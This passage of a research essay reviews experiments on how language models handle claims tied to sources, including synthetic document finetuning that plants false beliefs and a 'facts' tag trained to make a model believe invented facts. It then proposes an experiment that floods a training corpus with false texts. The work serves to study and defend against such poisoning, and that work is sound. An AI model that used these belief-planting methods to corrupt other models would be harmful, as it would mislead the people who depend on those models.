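An earlier experiment tested whether a model relies less on claims from a bad source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

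1. The model read questions and answers about the renamed people, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen." It also read definitions that said who each string stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings too. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.
2. The model read new definitions with both tags, about different people, but no questions or answers about them. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was right.

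Afterward, the model answered questions about the new people more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but significant. Since the tags had no meaning before training, the model must have learned from the first stage which tag marked reliable definitions.

The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so its preference for the reliable tag did not come from failing to learn the definitions with the other tag. This is a small example of what the flat-Earth argument requires, that a model can learn a claim as text without relying on it to answer questions.

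But the separation was incomplete. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on people with a false definition than on people with no definition, so the false definitions had some influence even though ignoring them would have lowered the training loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model associated the two names in each definition simply because they appeared together. If so, a record that contains "Earth" and "flat" might have a similar effect whatever source it gives.

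The learned trust disappeared when a definition gave the famous name before the string. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model also did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag was usually right and the unreliable tag usually wrong, instead of always. When the reliable tag was right often enough, the model relied on that tag's occasional false definitions more than on true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data showed which were false. A source with a good record could exploit this, like the invented websites that publish accurate football scores for years before they call the Earth flat.

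The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It also occurred in models trained from scratch. Modern models are far larger than the one in the main experiment, so they may learn to discount unreliable sources better. But a tag with a fixed record of being right or wrong is much easier to judge than a person who is right about football and wrong about astronomy.

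### Recognizing a source from its behavior

According to the flat-Earth argument, more instances of a false claim teach the model about the people who make it. This knowledge would be most useful if the model could apply it to new text, for example by recognizing an unsigned post as the work of a group it had read about. *Taken out of context* (2023) calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use facts from its training data that are not in the prompt.

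*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) describes an experiment with three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own previous answers matched one chatbot's behaviour, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

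GPT-4o could infer the name Pangolin but had trouble with Albatross and Axolotl, and examples of Axolotl's answers made the model less likely to give that name. A smaller version of GPT-4o had trouble with all three. Both models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot. Versions without the finetuning never identified the chatbots, so the successes came from the descriptions.

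An answer in German is an unusually obvious clue, and the groups behind flat-Earth pages would be much harder to tell apart. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but this result is only limited evidence that a model would connect what it has learned about a source with an unsigned text.

### Marks that switch a claim on or off

Factual syntax and the wording for communication acts are marks that should determine how the model treats a claim. Slocum and colleagues tested a cruder mark while planting false claims with synthetic document finetuning. They began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

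The warnings reduced belief only in the least plausible claims. They made little or no difference for the more plausible ones, even when the researchers made the warning more conspicuous by calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan." But when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and classified the documents as false. Either the models did not use this ability during training, or they learned the claims despite it.

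This is the most worrying result for contextualization, because it shows that a model can adopt what a false text says even when the text is correctly labeled. But after the warning, each document went on for hundreds of words as if the claim were true, and training rewarded the model for predicting all of those words. Contextualization would instead attribute each statement to its source and give the model a separate wording for stating what is true. The warnings also did help with implausible claims, and a flat Earth would be one of these as long as the rest of the corpus still made it implausible.

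Another way of marking false claims worked much better. The researchers put the false story in a chat model's instructions, labeled it false, and told the model to pretend during the conversation that it was true. They finetuned the model on such conversations. When they then removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted any of the false claims. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents also helped, but the model still adopted some of the claims.

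Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend makes the model take on a role, and that it learns the false claims as part of that role without changing its usual answers. This resembles the idea that a model learns separate personas for reliable and unreliable writers. If this explanation is right, contextualized records would keep claims tied to their sources only if they made the model predict each speaker in a similarly separate way. A record names the speaker but contains no instruction to play a part, so it is unclear whether its effect would be more like that of the warning or that of the instruction.

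Sutradhar and Roger used a mark for the opposite purpose. They trained a model to believe any fact placed in a "facts" tag in its instructions. They had another language model invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and write 200 to 500 documents about each. Every training example began with one fact in the tag, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. The training penalty applied only to the document, so the model learned to use the tag without learning to write it.

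The training data also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Other examples had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and the model learned to answer these as it had before.

The tests used facts the model had not seen in training, and answers that cited the instructions still did not count as belief. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, so most of the increase came from the first 100 facts.

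So a model can learn what a mark means as a general rule instead of one fact at a time. LawZero's proposal depends on this, because factual syntax has to work on subjects where the model has rarely or never seen that syntax. But the hundred facts had at least 200 documents each, or at least 20,000 in total. The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for false facts from two public datasets.

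In the experiment, the untrained model kept the false fact tied to its source, but training on a fairly small number of facts taught it to assert most such facts without attribution. A developer might accidentally cause the same change by training a model on attributed records and then post-training it to give confident answers without naming sources.

In this experiment too, some of the training's effect leaked to false statements outside the tag. The researchers measured how strongly the model's internal activity pointed to words such as "false" and "wrong." For a false fact in the tag, the trained model's reading was close to zero, about the same as for true facts. For a false statement in the instructions but outside the tag, the reading was higher, but still lower than in the original model.

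A result about invented things is more encouraging for LawZero. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts or a made-up river were real. Models finetuned on untagged documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. The model trained with the tag kept most of it, even though its training covered thousands of false facts. This suggests that a consistent tag can contain much of the damage from false text. But they also trained the model directly to answer as it had before finetuning when the tag was missing. LawZero could not do the same for factual questions, because it has no earlier model whose answers it could copy.

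### Corrected posts

A correction goes further than attribution because it includes what actually happened. In the bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu also trained a copy of the model on corrected versions of the Facebook posts. In 3 of 36 answers, this copy asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 15 after training on the false posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The three sets of text were the same length and appeared at the same positions in training.

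The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to mean much, so there is no good evidence that the corrected posts spread the false claim. The corrected posts did help with decisions. The researchers asked each model how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, which was 24, and checked whether its answer was above 50 or above 100. This check gave the wrong result in 86 of 96 cases after training on false posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts. But by the end of training, no model gave the number 24, not even those trained on the corrected posts.

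In the separate test of wording, "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58% to 67% of answers, while a description of charges for deliberately lit fires led to none. If a contextualization pipeline paraphrased a police statement about legal action as "arrests", it could therefore create a false claim and attribute it to the police.

Training a model on corrections after it had learned false claims was less successful. In one experiment with capitals, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones and then trained the model on the true statements. It preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game where a player picks a capital based on the model's yes-or-no answers, the player was right only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. With a model that had never learned the false capitals but had the same corrective training,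 the player was right 88.4% of the time.

This is a reason to prefer a method that changes the corpus before training, though the evidence is limited to one model and three runs. It also applies mainly to corpora that lack the truth. When the researchers added the false statements beside the true ones, as in a flood of false claims, the player was right 82.7% of the time after correction.

Training on corrected posts does not show what training on communication acts would do, because a corrected post gives the model the right account. A communication act would record only that a Facebook user claimed police had made over 180 arrests for arson, so the model would have to learn from other records that the claim was wrong. Nobody has trained a fourth copy of the model on such records, although the researchers' setup would make this easy.

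### When models read attributed claims

Experiments that put a claim in a model's prompt bear less directly on the proposal, because they do not change the model's parameters. They can still show how well a model trained on ordinary text distinguishes "S said X" from "X."

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined models' answers about a set of documents and found a pattern it calls attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns quoted in a news article became the model's own assertions. Sometimes a model wrote that something "is seen as" dangerous without saying who sees it that way. The documents gave the sources, so the models lost the attribution while writing their answers.

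*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how much new information changes a model's probability for a claim. The researchers introduced the information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that." The second wording reduced the change by 2.0 to 5.4 points in six of seven setups, and the result for the seventh was unclear. In all seven, it also made the model more likely to treat the information as evidence against the claim.

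A careful reader might also trust an unnamed "someone" less, but a weak source should normally leave the reader's opinion roughly unchanged, not push it the other way. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned that people say "someone said" when they doubt a claim. Another possibility is that the models reasoned about the conversation instead of the claim. If the first explanation is right, a model trained on attributed records might need to avoid or unlearn the habit of treating "someone said" as a sign of doubt, because almost every true statement in contextualized data would also be something that someone said.

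Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources and found that the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. But repeating the information from the less credible sources could reverse this preference. Repetition could sway the models even when they were given the sources, which is the error the proposal most needs to avoid. Training with the compulsory step might teach a model to recognize that repeated claims are not independent evidence, but ordinary training evidently does not do so reliably.

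Other tests find the opposite error, where a model fails to report a belief because it is false. The KaBLE benchmark, which *Belief in the Machine* (2024) used to test language models, includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. Suzgun and colleagues found in 2025 that models answered "no" more often when X was false.

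In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this test with ten open models, 1,000 statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe," the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. With "I vaguely remember," the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt," the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements.

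In about 43% of the sampled answers, the models' written reasoning checked whether the statement was true, although the question was only about what the user believed. On false statements, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false statements with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48% to 81%. The models could therefore report a false belief, but they often confused reporting it with judging whether it was true.

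LawZero's two wordings could help here, since each question would show whether it was about the world or about what somebody said. The benchmark is a fairly easy case, though, because the belief is in the same prompt as the question. A model trained on contextualized data would have to remember who said what among millions of records.

### Two models and one flooded corpus

The most direct test would train two models from scratch on the same flooded corpus, one in its original form and one as attributed records. Researchers could run it as follows:

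1. They choose several hundred questions with known answers. Some are about invented facts, such as the length of an imaginary river, so that the only evidence is what people write about them. Others, such as the shape of the Earth, have many consequences elsewhere in the corpus.
2. They add false texts from invented claimants at several doses. Using the numbers from the frequency calculation, each question could have 980 true texts and either 0, 20, 1,020 or 9,020 false ones. They also vary the number of true texts, to separate the effect of the number of instances from the effect of the false share.
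3. They convert a copy of the whole corpus, including the ordinary web pages, into communication acts and factual observations.
4. They train both models with the same architecture and number of parameters. Attribution makes the corpus longer, so they repeat the comparison, once with the same number of original sentences and once with the same amount of computation.
5. They ask each model for the answer, for something that depends on the answer, such as a sailing distance, and for what the claimants say. The attributed model gets the first two kinds of question in factual syntax.

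*MAPLE* uses a similar design and notes that it would work for any metadata that separates competing answers, such as publication date or source type.

The comparison needs two more models to explain a good result. One would train on the original text with the source, venue and time at the top of each document. If it did as well as the attributed model, a separate factual syntax would be unnecessary. The other would train on attributed records with the sources shuffled at random. If it also did well, the protection would come from the wording of the records rather than the information about who said what.

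The test should also include true claims supported only by testimony, such as a bridge collapse reported by several unrelated sources. Otherwise a model that adopted none of the claims in its training text could pass. The table shows how to interpret the attributed model's main results as the number of false texts grows.

| False answers | Knowledge of the claimants | True claims based on testimony | Interpretation |
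|---|---|---|---|
| As rare as without the flood | Improves | The model accepts them | Attribution works as the flat-Earth passage describes |
| As rare as without the flood | Improves | The model does not accept them | The model has learned to ignore testimony |
| As rare as without the flood | Does not improve | The model accepts them | The model avoids the falsehood but learns nothing about the claimants |
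| Increase as in the ordinary model | Improves | The model accepts them | The claim leaks from the records into the model's own answers |

The result will quite likely fall between the first row and the last, because false definitions had a small but persistent influence in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The most useful finding would then be how many false texts it takes for the attributed model to start failing. If it took, for instance, ten times as many as for the ordinary model, attribution would be a valuable defense but would not remove the problem.

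Ordinary next-word training on the records would test only the claim about the dataset. To test the full proposal, researchers would have to train another model with the compulsory step, which makes it estimate whether each asserted claim is true. Without that step, the model trained on attributed records may have had so little practice with factual syntax that its answers are poor evidence of what it has learned.

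The models should have at least 1 billion parameters, because the effect of reliable and unreliable tags was hard to detect in smaller ones. They should also be trained several times with different random starting points, because three runs on the same false posts in the bushfire experiment produced 5, 2 and 8 false assertions out of 12.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens. Rewriting that much text would cost roughly $16,000 to $80,000 at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid for generated text. The invented claimants would add very little to the cost, because the researchers would know the source of every false text before they wrote it.
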